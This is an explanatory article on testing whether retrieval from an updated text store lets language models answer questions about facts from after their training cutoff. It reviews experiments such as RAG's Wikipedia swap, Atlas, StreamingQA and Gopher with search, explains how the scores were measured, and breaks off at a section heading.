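# Can retrieval from an updated text store give a language model facts newer than its training? Tests on unseen facts

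## How a model can answer from a text store, and what a fair test must separate

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Facts that appear often enough in the text end up in the weights. When training stops, the weights stop changing. In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write the finished model as a fixed formula, y = f_θ(x), in which the answer y depends only on the input x and the weights θ.

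A model answering from its weights alone can't report an election held after its developers gathered the training text. Its *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. Its *stored knowledge*, which papers usually call parametric knowledge, is whatever it can answer from its weights alone. Even a new model is some months out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, an overview page for developers, lists a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff of June 2026 for that model. Anthropic's list of current models gives the same cutoff for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, so a newer model doesn't always have newer knowledge.

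Developers can retrain a model to update its knowledge, but retraining is expensive and the model starts going out of date again immediately. A cheaper method is to leave the weights unchanged and supply newer text when the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it requires an external collection of passages to search, called a *text store* (also datastore, index or corpus). The method needs testing because models sometimes give the old answer even when the supplied text contains the new one, and sometimes give the right answer without needing the text.

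### From the question to the answer

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), a study of models with web search, uses the question "Who is the CEO of PayPal?" as an example. Enrique Lores took the job on 1 March 2026, but a model trained on text from before then has Alex Chriss stored in its weights as the answer.

The standard design for getting from that question to "Enrique Lores" goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the text store into short passages. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder, a smaller neural network, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Their encoder came from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question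 Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) and produces vectors of 768 numbers.

When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The *retriever*, the component that picks passages, compares the question with each passage by dot product, which multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. For example, take invented vectors of three numbers instead of 768, with the question at (2, 1, 0). A passage on Lores's appointment at (2, 1, 1) scores 2×2 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 5. A passage on PayPal's early history at (1, 0, 2) scores 2, and one about a football match at (0, 1, 3) scores 1. The scores reflect relevance only because Karpukhin and colleagues trained the encoders on pairs of questions and passages, raising the dot product of each true pair and lowering the dot products of the question with other passages.

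The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages. Lewis and colleagues trained with k at 5 or 10, and Karpukhin and colleagues give 20 to 100 as the usual range. The system joins these passages to the question, and the language model that writes the answer, here the *reader*, continues from the combined text. The 2020 version did this once per passage and then added up the answers' probabilities, giving more weight to passages the retriever had scored highly:

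p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

with the sum running over the top k. More recent systems, as Asai and colleagues describe them, mostly paste the retrieved text into the prompt of an existing model with no further training. Either way, nobody has to touch the reader's weights when PayPal changes its chief executive. Somebody encodes a new passage and adds it to the store.

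BM25, the classic alternative to vector retrieval, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. According to *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021), its score depends on how often a shared word occurs, how rare it is across the store and how long the document is. BM25 can miss a relevant passage that uses different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, where the useful passage says "villain", leaving BM25 few words to match. Its advantage here is that it needs no training and so has no cutoff of its own, unlike a vector encoder, which is a trained network.

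### New facts and changed facts

Two kinds of fact can postdate a model's cutoff, and the two kinds test different things. A *new fact* did not exist before the cutoff, like the winner of a later election. A *changed fact* had one value before the cutoff and a different one after it, like a footballer's club or the head of PayPal.

When a fact is new, the model has no stored answer. It may guess or decline, but nothing in its weights conflicts with the retrieved passage, so a failure means that the retriever missed the page or the reader failed to use it correctly. When a fact has changed, the weights hold a specific, confident answer that used to be correct, and the retrieved page contradicts it. Only in this case can a model give a *stale answer*, one that was right before the cutoff and is now out of date. Walters and colleagues built their whole test from 225 changed facts, each with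 an outdated and a current value on record, so that they could separate stale answers from other mistakes.

A system can therefore do well on new facts and still fail on changed ones. A benchmark that mixes the two in unknown proportions gives a score that is hard to interpret.

### Three conditions and the errors between them

In a good experiment, the model answers the same questions under three conditions. In the *closed-book* condition, it gets only the question. In the retrieval condition, the full system runs, and the retriever chooses passages from the store. In the *gold-passage* condition, which some papers call open-book or oracle, the experimenter bypasses the retriever and gives the model the passage that contains the answer.

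Suppose a model scores 20% closed-book, 65% with retrieval and 90% with the gold passage (invented figures). The store adds 45 points to the closed-book score. Retrieval errors account for the 25 points between retrieval and the gold passage, since the reader could have answered those questions if it had received the right page. The last 10 points are questions the model gets wrong even with the gold passage, either because the reader makes a mistake or because the question is faulty, for example ambiguously worded or marked against an out-of-date reference answer.

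Real results can look very different. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, ran closed-book, retrieval and gold-passage conditions on small models, using established question sets rather than post-cutoff facts. Pandey first sorted each model's questions into those it answered correctly closed-book and those it did not, and reported the two groups separately. Weighting the groups by their size gives the overall scores of the largest model in the main experiment, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, with a vector retriever:

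| | Invented example | Qwen2.5-7B, Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 20% | 18.5% |
| Retrieval | 65% | 15.5% |
| Gold-passage | 90% | 22.7% |
| Gain from the store | +45 points | −3.0 points |
| Retriever's loss | 25 points | 7.2 points |
| Reader's loss or faulty question | 10 points | 77.3 points |

The store made this model worse, and the reason is visible only because Pandey split the questions by whether the model had previously answered them correctly. With retrieval, the model correctly answered 8.0% of the questions it had missed, but got wrong 51.2% of those it had got right. Any gain from a store is also a net figure, so a gain of 45 points may well be 50 won and 5 lost. The loss Pandey measured doesn't show that retrieval fails in general, because it depends on the model, the prompt and the scoring. In Walters and colleagues' tests, which let models search and open pages,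 an open model of similar size, qwen3-8b, correctly answered 85.8% of the open questions it attempted.

The gold-passage condition has weaknesses too. Pandey chose each gold passage by searching for the answer as a string of characters, and a passage can contain the right name for an unrelated reason. The condition may also differ from retrieval in more than the presence of the right page. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) gave three models every article needed for a question plus 20 irrelevant ones, and compared this with retrieval from a store of 609 articles. All three models did better with the supplied articles at every setting up to 100 retrieved results. But the models received different candidate texts in the two arms, as the paper acknowledges, so the gap reflects the whole retrieval arrangement, and the retriever's misses may explain only part of it.

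### Scoring the answers

Free-text answers are usually scored by *exact match*. The scoring program converts the model's answer and the reference answer to lower case, removes punctuation and articles such as "the", and awards a point only if the results are identical. If the reference answer is "Enrique Lores", then "Enrique Lores." is marked correct, but "Lores" is marked wrong, and so is "Enrique Lores, since March 2026", even though it is a better answer. When Pandey counted such wordy or partial answers as correct, the 7B model's gold-passage score on questions it had missed closed-book rose from 14.6% to about 21%. That is a large relative change, but the model still failed most of these questions.

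One remedy is to make the model end with a fixed answer line that a program can grade. Walters and colleagues did this and found that the line itself changed the model's behaviour. With it, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, endorsed false claims 17.5 percentage points less often. They therefore treat their failure rates for Luna's own web search as probably too low.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem and bring in luck. If a model truly knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest, with a chance c of hitting the right option, its accuracy will be

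accuracy = k + (1 − k) × c

which is the decomposition behind the guessing analysis in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). Solving for k gives the *chance-corrected accuracy*:

k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, c is 0.25, so a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20%, and a score of 25% becomes zero. *MuseBench* (2026) applies the same formula to each question, with c equal to one divided by the number of options, and notes that a model scoring below chance gets a negative score. This can happen with changed facts. If the old value is among the options, a model that remembers it will keep choosing it and score below 25%.

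The formula assumes that models guess blindly, which they rarely do. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes how a model can pick the right option because it is the least implausible of the four, without recognising it as the answer. If a model can always rule out one wrong option, its real guessing rate is one in three, and the same 40% corrects to 10%, half the earlier figure. The paper proposes pooling the options of several questions. With five four-option questions, the model chooses from 20 candidates and the guessing rate drops to one in 20.

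### Four ways a test can mislead

Even with three conditions and a careful score, a result can mislead if the model saw the "unseen" fact in training. Stated cutoffs are an unreliable way to rule this out. Anthropic's overview page lists February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, defined as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic's support page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. A fact from April 2025 falls between the two dates, so a test should not count it as unseen. Attempts to measure cutoffs from outside, such as *Dated Data* (2024) and *LLMLagBench* (2025), often find dates that differ from the developer's.

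A model can also guess some unseen facts, because companies announce successions before they happen and incumbents mostly win. Walters and colleagues dropped every change that took effect on or before 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of their models, and every change announced before that month. GPT-5.6 Luna still answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without search, so the gain from search for that model on those questions has to be measured from 23.3%, not from zero. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a set of dated financial questions, includes only facts that are hard to infer reliably from earlier information, such as the interest-rate decision from a central bank's meeting. Each decision is new, but one with two or three plausible outcomes is not especially hard to guess.

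How often a model guesses also varies between conditions. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats and gave them pages that named only the broader family of diseases. With these pages, three mid-sized models were 13.8 points less likely to decline to answer than with pages that named neither the disease nor its family, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. Some of the apparent gain from a store may therefore be guesses prompted by relevant pages that lack the answer.

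A test can also mislead if the experimenters built the store from the questions. A retriever searching 609 articles picked for a benchmark has an easier job than one searching 21 million passages or the open web. The wording of the questions also matters. Karpukhin and colleagues' vector retriever beat BM25, a word-matching method, on four of five question sets. On Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, a passage with the answer was among the vector retriever's top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. The exception was SQuAD, where BM25 led by 68.8% to 63.2%. The people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words, which helps a word-matching method. A store can also make retrievers look worse than they are. Pandey's store held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and no retrieval method found a single answer in it for a further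 set of 500 questions on obscure subjects, so a score on those questions would reflect what the store lacked rather than how well the retrievers worked.

An accuracy figure also doesn't show where the answers came from. Lewis and colleagues found that their system got 11.8% of Natural Questions right in cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, so those answers must have come at least partly from the weights. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) found a much larger effect in a system that retrieved the right document almost every time. On questions from KILT, a benchmark that relies heavily on Wikipedia, the reader still got 67% right with all the retrieved text removed.

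Closed-book scores show this only on average. Telling the sources apart for a single question requires comparing the model's results with and without a page, as Rayeed and colleagues do when they subtract the closed-book outcome from the outcome with a page. Changed facts make this easier, because stored knowledge could produce the current value only by a lucky guess. An outdated answer is more ambiguous, because it may come from stored knowledge or from an old page in the store. In the PayPal case, the model cited an outdated article on the company's own site. To get around this problem, Lewis and colleagues kept the trained model fixed, replaced its store with one from a different date, and checked whether the answers changed with it.

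## Replacing the text store under a trained model: experiments of 2020 to 2022

In that experiment, Lewis and colleagues trained their system, RAG, with a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, then replaced the text store with an older one built from a December 2016 copy. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates and used a single template to write a question about each post, such as "Who is the President of Peru?" RAG answered every question with each store, and Lewis and colleagues marked the answers against the leaders of both years.

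| Store | Leaders of 2016 | Leaders of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

All four scores come from the same weights, but the answers changed with the text store. With the 2016 copy, RAG named about 57 of the 82 leaders of 2016 and about three of the leaders of 2018. If the reader, a 400-million-parameter model called BART, had answered from knowledge stored in its weights, changing the store would have made little difference.

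The model still answered some questions correctly with the wrong store, three times as many with the 2018 copy as with the 2016 copy. Wikipedia's contents probably account for much of that. A 2018 article about a presidency tends to mention the previous president, while a 2016 article can name the next one only if the election has already happened, as it had for Donald Trump by December 2016. BART may also have supplied some of these answers from its weights. Lewis and colleagues reported no closed-book score for the 82 questions, so it is unclear how many answers came from each source. They reported no gold-passage score either, so it is also unclear whether the retriever or the reader caused the errors on the 30% of questions that the model got wrong with the matching store.

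The test was also small. One leader is worth 1.2 points, so the gap between 70% and 68% is one or two people.

### Atlas and the crossed swap

Two years later, in *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) ran a larger swap with better controls. Their system, also called Atlas, uses an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model as its reader. The reader's encoder processes each retrieved passage separately, together with the question, and its decoder then draws on all the passages at once as it writes the answer.

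Unlike Lewis and colleagues, they trained the retriever and the reader together on ordinary text before giving the system any questions. They blanked out about 15% of a passage, had the retriever fetch 20 other passages, and trained the reader to fill the blanks with their help. The reader's success then served as the retriever's training signal. Each fetched passage got a target score proportional to

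p(missing words | passage, blanked text)

and training pushed the retriever's own scores towards these targets, so that it learned to prefer passages that made the right words more probable. By the time Atlas saw its first question, its reader had had a good deal of practice at using retrieved text.

The questions for the swap came from TempLAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that Dhingra and colleagues (2022) built from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. The correct answers in TempLAMA change over time, and Izacard and colleagues kept questions whose 2017 and 2020 answers differ. For example, the answer to "Theo Walcott plays for ___" is Arsenal in 2017 and Everton in 2020. Izacard and colleagues used 248 questions for fine-tuning (further training on the task itself), 112 for development and 806 for the test.

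The Atlas paper fine-tuned its model on the 2017 answers with a 2017 copy of Wikipedia as the store, then tested it with the 2017 store and with a 2020 store, scoring each run against both years' answers. It also repeated the experiment with the 2020 answers in training. The closed-book comparison was T5, fine-tuned on the same questions and given no store. The scores are exact-match percentages.

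| Fine-tuned on | Store at test time | Atlas, 2017 answers | Atlas, 2020 answers | Closed-book T5, 2017 answers | Closed-book T5, 2020 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 answers | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2017 answers | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2020 answers | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2020 answers | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

With training answers and text store both from 2017, Atlas got 57.7% of the 2017 answers right and T5 got 12.1%, so T5 could not answer most of the questions from its stored knowledge. In the same run, Atlas gave the 2020 answer to only 1.5% of questions, so its weights and the 2017 store supplied almost none of the 2020 answers before the swap.

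Replacing the store raised Atlas's share of current answers from 1.5% to 53.1% (roughly 428 questions), with no further training. Nothing else changed, so the new store must be responsible for the increase. Atlas still gave the 2017 answer to 10.2% of questions (roughly 82), and about 37% of its answers (roughly 296) matched neither year.

The runs with 2020 training answers test whether swapping the store also works backward in time. It might not, for example because recent facts are more common in the model's training text. Atlas fine-tuned on 2020 answers scored 50.1% on the 2017 answers when given the 2017 store, and only 4.2% of its answers were the 2020 ones.

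The crossed design also allows a comparison that Izacard and colleagues don't make explicit. The two runs that used the 2020 store had the same test questions and differed only in the answers that Atlas saw in fine-tuning. The version trained on 2020 answers gave the current answer 60.5% of the time and the old one 3.5% of the time. The version trained on 2017 answers gave the current answer 53.1% of the time and the old one 10.2% of the time. Mentions of former clubs in the 2020 Wikipedia can't explain that difference, because both versions searched the same copy.

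Facts stored in the model's weights may explain the 6.7-point rise in old answers from Atlas. In the closed-book test, T5 produced 12.1% of the 2017 answers after fine-tuning on 2017 answers, but only 4.8% after fine-tuning on 2020 answers, a difference of 7.3 points. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples from a given year seems to bring out whatever facts from that year the weights already hold. The similar size of the two effects makes stored knowledge a plausible source of the old answers from Atlas, but fine-tuning may also have affected the retriever.

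### Had the readers already seen the new answers?

Swapping the text store this way shows that the store controls the answer. It does not show whether the facts were in the model's training text, and the dates of that text make it doubtful that they were unseen.

Lewis and colleagues give no date for the training text of BART, the language model in RAG. BART came out in 2019, after the newer of the two Wikipedia copies, so its training text could have covered the leaders of 2018. They then fine-tuned it with the 2018 store in place. The 2016 leaders served as the "update" in this test, but those facts were older than the store used in fine-tuning.

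Atlas is a clearer case, because its reader's training text was newer than both of the stores in the swap. Izacard and colleagues pre-trained it on a Wikipedia copy dated 20 December 2021 and on web pages from a 2020 Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. It is hard to say how much of this text the reader retained. Pre-training ran for 10,000 steps of 128 passages, so the reader filled in blanks for at most 1.28 million of the collection's 387 million passages. Those may not have included one about Theo Walcott, but that possibility is not enough to call his 2020 club unseen.

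T5 without the extra training looks like a better candidate for a reader that lacks the newer facts. It got only 3.6% of the 2020 answers right, even after fine-tuning on 2020 answers. Izacard and colleagues attribute this to training text that predates 2020, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a "2020 answer" is any answer that was true in 2020, including some that were already true before T5's release. For example, Walcott joined Everton in January 2018, more than a year before T5 came out. T5 also did poorly on the 2017 answers, which its training text should have covered, so part of the problem must be that it recalls such facts badly whatever their date.

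The comparison doesn't include Atlas's own reader without a text store. The table uses T5 instead, but T5 didn't have the reader's additional training on 2020 and 2021 text, so its score is not a proper closed-book baseline for the 53.1% Atlas scored after the swap.

Atlas had trained on text from 2021 and then on 2020 answers, but when it searched a 2017 Wikipedia, half of its answers matched the 2017 ones. Following an older store despite newer training is a harder test for a retrieval system than filling a gap in its knowledge.

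### A newer Wikipedia can lower the score

Izacard and colleagues also tested Atlas on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, using copies of Wikipedia from different dates. This time they fine-tuned Atlas separately with each copy, so the model changed along with the text store.

| Wikipedia copy | Fine-tuned on 64 questions | Fine-tuned on the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 44.7 | 63.2 |
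| December 2018 | 45.1 | 64.0 |
| August 2019 | 44.1 | 62.4 |
| December 2020 | 44.0 | 61.1 |
| December 2021 | 41.3 | 59.6 |

Atlas scored best with the copy of Wikipedia closest to the date when Google gathered the questions. With full training, its score fell 4.4 points when the copy was three years newer. At least part of the drop comes from the answer key, which has not changed since the questions were collected. For example, the key gives 2018 as the last time Ireland beat England at Twickenham. Ireland won there again in 2022, so a system with a recent enough store would give the better answer and be marked wrong. Testing an updated store on an old benchmark can therefore make the update look harmful.

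In *RA-DIT*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) similarly replaced the text store used by Meta's LLaMA 65B. The model scored 42.6% on Natural Questions with a 2018 Wikipedia and 41.8% with a 2021 one, but the test used at most 2,500 questions, so the 0.8-point gap is within sampling error.

### Four quarters of news

A proper test of unseen facts needs a reader whose training text stops on a known date, and questions about what happened afterwards. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test, built at DeepMind from about 11 million dated English news articles published between 2007 and 2020. Each question has a date on which someone might have asked it. One question, dated 30 May 2020, is about the name of Donald Trump's plan to speed up a Covid-19 vaccine. The answer, Operation Warp Speed, comes from an article published 11 days earlier.

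Human annotators wrote 8,758 of the test questions, and a large language model generated another 27,620 from the articles. A question was included only if three annotators agreed that it was factual, unambiguous and grammatical. There are four quarterly sets of questions for 2020. Each set contains *recent* questions, about articles from the month before the question date, and *past* questions, about articles from as far back as 2007.

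Liška and colleagues then prepared three versions of each of two readers, a 448-million-parameter language model in a RAG-style system and T5 in the same passage-by-passage design that Atlas uses. The stale version had trained on news up to the end of 2019. The fine-tuned version started from the stale one and trained further on each month's articles in turn. The retrained version had trained on news up to the end of 2020. They had less control over T5's training data because Google had already trained it on other text, but T5 came out in 2019, so that text included nothing from 2020.

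They scored the answers mainly by *F1*, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. A model can therefore score well above zero even when most of its answers are wrong. The stale 448-million-parameter reader, answering recent questions closed-book, scored 18.2 on F1 but matched only 7.4% of the answers exactly.

These are the F1 scores on the recent, model-generated questions:

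| Reader | Closed-book | Store with the 2020 articles | Gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448M model, stale | 18.2 | 33.9 | |
| 448M model, fine-tuned monthly | 22.9 | 33.8 | |
| 448M model, retrained | 23.9 | 36.9 | |
| T5, stale | | 56.2 | 72.7 |
| T5, fine-tuned monthly | | 57.8 | 73.3 |
| T5, retrained | | 57.0 | 73.4 |

With the up-to-date store, the stale 448-million-parameter model scored 15.7 points more than it did closed-book, but that gain comes from 14 years of news, not from the 2020 articles alone. The quarterly results better show what the new articles added, because they compare a store that stops one quarter before the questions with one that runs up to the quarter of the questions. The newer store raised the stale small model's score from 24.6 to 33.7, a gain of about nine points. Retraining the model with the 2020 articles included, and with no store, gained 5.7 points.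 Adding the articles to the store also took far less computation than retraining from scratch, which took 200,000 training steps. Even the monthly fine-tuning took 10,000 steps each time.

With the same up-to-date store, however, the retrained small model scored 2.9 points higher than the stale one. For T5, the retrained reader scored 0.8 points higher than the stale one and the fine-tuned reader 1.6 points higher. Liška and colleagues conclude that updating the store brings the major gain and updating the reader adds to it. Their results support this, but the gain from updating the reader is uneven. Fine-tuning did not improve the small model once it had the updated store. The gain from retraining T5 is about as large as the margin of error in their quarterly results (±0.7 points), so only the fine-tuned T5 is clearly ahead of the stale one.

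T5 gained far more than the small model in the same quarterly comparison. The stale T5 reader scored 34.1 with a store that ended one quarter before the questions, and 56.5 with articles up to the quarter of the questions. The two groups of questions differ slightly, but not enough to produce a 22-point jump.

Much of the remaining loss comes from the retriever. When Liška and colleagues gave the stale T5 reader the gold passage, it scored 72.7, 16.5 points higher than with retrieved passages. People answering the same questions scored 77.4. On exact match, however, the people scored 56.1% and the stale reader with gold passages 61.8%, because people word their answers more freely than a model trained on the answer format.

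#### Where an updated reader helps

Liška and colleagues sorted questions by how often the people, companies and places in them appear in the news, to find out which questions benefit from an updated reader. For example, a question about the date of Google's annual developer conference contains a very frequent name, while one about which actress plays Vanessa Woodfield contains a rare name.

Closed-book F1 was about 10 points higher on questions with frequent names, presumably because the model had seen those names far more often in training. The retriever's chance of ranking the right passage first, however, fell by about five points as names became more frequent, because a famous name appears in many articles that are nearly on the subject. In the full system the two effects roughly cancelled, so the overall score hardly varied with frequency. New articles in the store account for most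 of the benefit on rare names, while on common ones a reader with recent knowledge can make up for some of the retriever's mistakes.

They also grouped questions by how often the answer appears in the 2020 news. The retrained closed-book model beat the stale one by 10 to 15% when the answer was a frequent name. If a name was obscure in 2019 but common in 2020, a stale reader still treats it as an unlikely word to write. This may be why it does worse even when given the right article.

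#### Dates in the retriever

StreamingQA's store keeps growing, so a retriever can return articles from the wrong year. Liška and colleagues put the publication date at the start of each article and the question date at the start of each question, then trained the retriever with these dates included. On recent questions, the median gap between the dates of the retrieved and correct articles was 41 days, compared with 1,101 days (about three years) for a retriever trained without dates. The retriever trained with dates ranked the right passage in its top 20 for 57% of recent generated questions, against 43% for the one trained without them.

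Dates didn't help on past questions. These questions often contain their own time expression, such as "13 years ago", which the retriever may have confused with the question date. For recent questions from the last quarter of 2020, the retrieved articles cluster around the right months, but a smaller cluster falls in the last quarter of 2019, as if the retriever had matched the season but not the year.

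StreamingQA separates recent questions from past ones, but it doesn't separate new facts from changed ones. Liška and colleagues did make a preliminary split between questions whose answers will probably never change and those whose answers might. Their fine-tuned T5 system scored 49.4 on the stable past questions and 43.5 on the others. They left to future work the harder problem of articles from different dates that give conflicting answers.

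### Eighty questions for Gopher

Some of the same DeepMind researchers tried using the web as the text store, since nobody has to update it by hand. In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) connected Google Search to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without training the model further. The prompt contained 15 worked examples, each with a piece of evidence, a question and an answer, followed by the real question with evidence from the search.

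The system sent the question to Google word for word and took the text of the top 20 pages. It cut the pages into paragraphs of six sentences and ranked these by the words they shared with the question, giving rare words more weight. Gopher then wrote four answers for each of the 50 best paragraphs, one paragraph at a time. The system kept the one of these 200 answers to which Gopher had assigned the highest probability. For a fair comparison, the closed-book version also picked the most probable of 200 answers.

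Gopher's training text runs up to and including November 2020. For questions about later facts, Lazaridou and colleagues turned to SituatedQA, a dataset by Zhang and Choi (2021) that takes existing questions and attaches dates to them. They found 80 questions in its development set about facts from 2021 or later. The exact-match scores were:

| | All questions | 80 questions on 2021 and later |
|---|---|---|
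| Closed-book | 26.3% | 15.8% |
| With Google Search | 28.1% | 22.4% |

Search helped more on the later questions, by 6.6 points against 1.8, as one would hope, since Gopher's weights can't cover those questions. But Gopher with search still did worse on the later questions than on the whole set, even though Google had access to current pages. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge conflicts with the retrieved evidence, and that models handle such conflicts poorly.

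This may be right, but their experiment doesn't test it. For the 80 questions, they don't report how often the search found the answer, how well the model did when given the correct passage, or how many of its answers were out of date. Gopher got about 13 of the 80 right without search and about 18 with it. With so few questions, a score of 22.4% has a 95% margin of about nine points either way, so the drop from 28.1% could be chance.

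Other possible causes lie in the method. On Natural Questions, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the 50 paragraphs 85% of the time, yet the same system answered only 32.7% of the questions correctly, so it often chose a wrong answer when the right one was available. A selection rule that also considers how well a paragraph and an answer together predict the question raised the score to 38.4%, but Lazaridou and colleagues report only the simpler rule for the 80 later questions. A rule that relies on Gopher's own confidence might well favour familiar names over recent ones, which would look the same in the scores as a reader that disregards the evidence.

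A search made in 2022 for a fact from 2021 can also return a page with a later answer, which is then marked wrong, as with Natural Questions and the newer copies of Wikipedia.

### Fitting these results to the successful swaps

Put side by side, the four tests look very different in how much the new text helped:

| Test | Reader's training text ends | "New" answers date from | Score before and after the new text |
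|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | not stated (BART came out in 2019) | December 2018 | 4% → 68% |
| Atlas | December 2021 | 2020 | 1.5% → 53.1% |
| StreamingQA, stale T5 | 2019 | 2020 | F1 34.1 → 56.5 |
| Gopher with search | November 2020 | 2021 and later | 15.8% → 22.4% |

The gains were largest in the two tests where the reader model might already have seen the answers. Such exposure seems unlikely to be the main reason the swaps worked, since Atlas gave only 1.5% of the 2020 answers before it had the 2020 store. Differences in the stores, the questions and the training are enough to explain most of the gap between these tests and the others.

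Lewis et al. and Izacard et al. replaced the entire store. Once the 2020 Wikipedia had replaced the 2017 one, a player's old club could remain only as history in an article about the player's career. Liška et al. instead added to their store, which grew from 42.1 million to 47.6 million passages, so 88% of the text the retriever searched in 2020 was from earlier years. Google's web index also keeps old pages alongside new ones.

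The questions in the swaps were also easier to look up than questions about news. A search for "Who is the President of Peru?" easily finds an article whose main purpose is to answer it, and many of the test's questions have the same form. The answer to a news question may appear in only one sentence of one of several hundred similar reports.

Training matters as well. Atlas was trained with retrieved passages throughout pre-training, then fine-tuned on 248 questions of the same kind as those in the test, whereas Gopher had 15 examples in a prompt. Gopher could use evidence, since it scored 61.7% on Natural Questions when Lazaridou and colleagues gave it gold passages. It had much more trouble finding the answer in 50 paragraphs of mixed quality.

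StreamingQA's finding that a stale reader trails an updated one is consistent with the swap results, and Atlas shows the same pattern. Atlas scored 1.5% before the swap to the 2020 store and 53.1% after it, against 60.5% for the version fine-tuned on 2020 answers, so the new store supplied about 87% of the full 59-point gain. In StreamingQA, the new articles supplied about 93% of the equivalent gain for T5 and 75% for the smaller model. These shares aren't strictly comparable, since Izacard and colleagues changed only the year of the fine-tuning answers, while Liška and colleagues trained their readers on a year of news. Still, in both cases most of the improvement came from the store, and a smaller part came from updating the reader.

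Gopher can't be included in this comparison because it had no updated version. If the cause is a conflict between old knowledge and new evidence, as Lazaridou and colleagues suggest, many answers should be stale. Atlas is the only one of these later systems whose stale answers were counted. After its text store was swapped, 10.2% of its answers were stale and 36.7% were wrong for both years.

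## 910 questions from Wikipedia's pages on the events of late 2023

StreamingQA took 11 million news articles and a team of annotators to build, and the Gopher test yielded only 80 usable questions. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft used a much easier method. They took four months of Wikipedia's pages on current events, had a stronger model write questions about them, and checked the questions by hand. Anyone can repeat this for any recent month.

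They used the test to compare two ways of giving a model new facts, putting the pages in a text store and fine-tuning the model on them so that the facts end up in its weights. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Orca 2 7B, three open models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each. Mistral and Llama 2 were base models, which have learned only to continue text, while Orca 2 is Llama 2 with further training in following instructions. Current models are far stronger, so the differences between conditions matter more here than the scores.

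### Writing the questions

Wikipedia keeps a category page for 2023 events in the United States, sorted by month. Ovadia and colleagues collected its articles for August to November 2023, after the training cutoffs of all three models. They stripped out the web formatting, cut the text into short chunks and discarded the smallest ones.

GPT-4 wrote four multiple-choice questions for each remaining chunk, each with four options and one correct answer. Ovadia and colleagues told it to make the questions specific enough that a person could answer them without seeing the chunk or wondering what they referred to. "Who won the election?" would fail because it doesn't name the election. GPT-4 then picked the two most specific of the four, and the researchers checked the results by hand, which left 910 questions. One asks how Matthew Belk, a meteorologist at the National Weather Service, described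 the September 2023 floods in the northeastern United States. The options are a 50-year, 100-year, 200-year or 500-year event, and the correct answer is 200-year.

The same chunks served as the text store. An off-the-shelf encoder, bge-large-en, converted them into vectors, and the retriever placed up to five of the closest chunks before each question. Unlike Atlas's reader, these readers were not trained jointly with the retriever.

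Ovadia and colleagues fine-tuned the models by continued pre-training, which needs no questions or answers. The models predicted each next token (a word or part of a word) in the articles, as in their original training, but with smaller adjustments to the weights to preserve more of what they had already learned. Each model went through the articles at most five times. In a second version, GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each chunk, and the models trained on these as well.

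### Choosing an option by its probability

The models didn't write out any answers. A program appended each of the four options to the question in turn and recorded how probable the model found the result. These probabilities are tiny, so the program works with their logarithms:

log P(question + option) = log P(question) + log P(option | question)

The first term is the same for all four options, so the choice depends only on the second, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. One question is which event of 2021 people compared to the New York floods of September 2023, and the options are Hurricanes Katrina, Ida, Sandy and Harvey. Suppose the model gives "Hurricane" a probability of 0.8, then "Ida" 0.5 and "Sandy" 0.3 (invented figures). "Hurricane Ida" scores ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 = −0.92 and "Hurricane Sandy" scores ln 0.8 + ln 0.3 = −1.43. The program records the option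 with the highest score as the model's answer, so it would choose Ida over Sandy.

This avoids the wording problems of exact match, and the model has to choose an option. But a model that only slightly favors the right option gets as much credit as one that knows the answer. Long options are also at a disadvantage, because each extra word adds a negative number to the option's score.

### What retrieval and fine-tuning added

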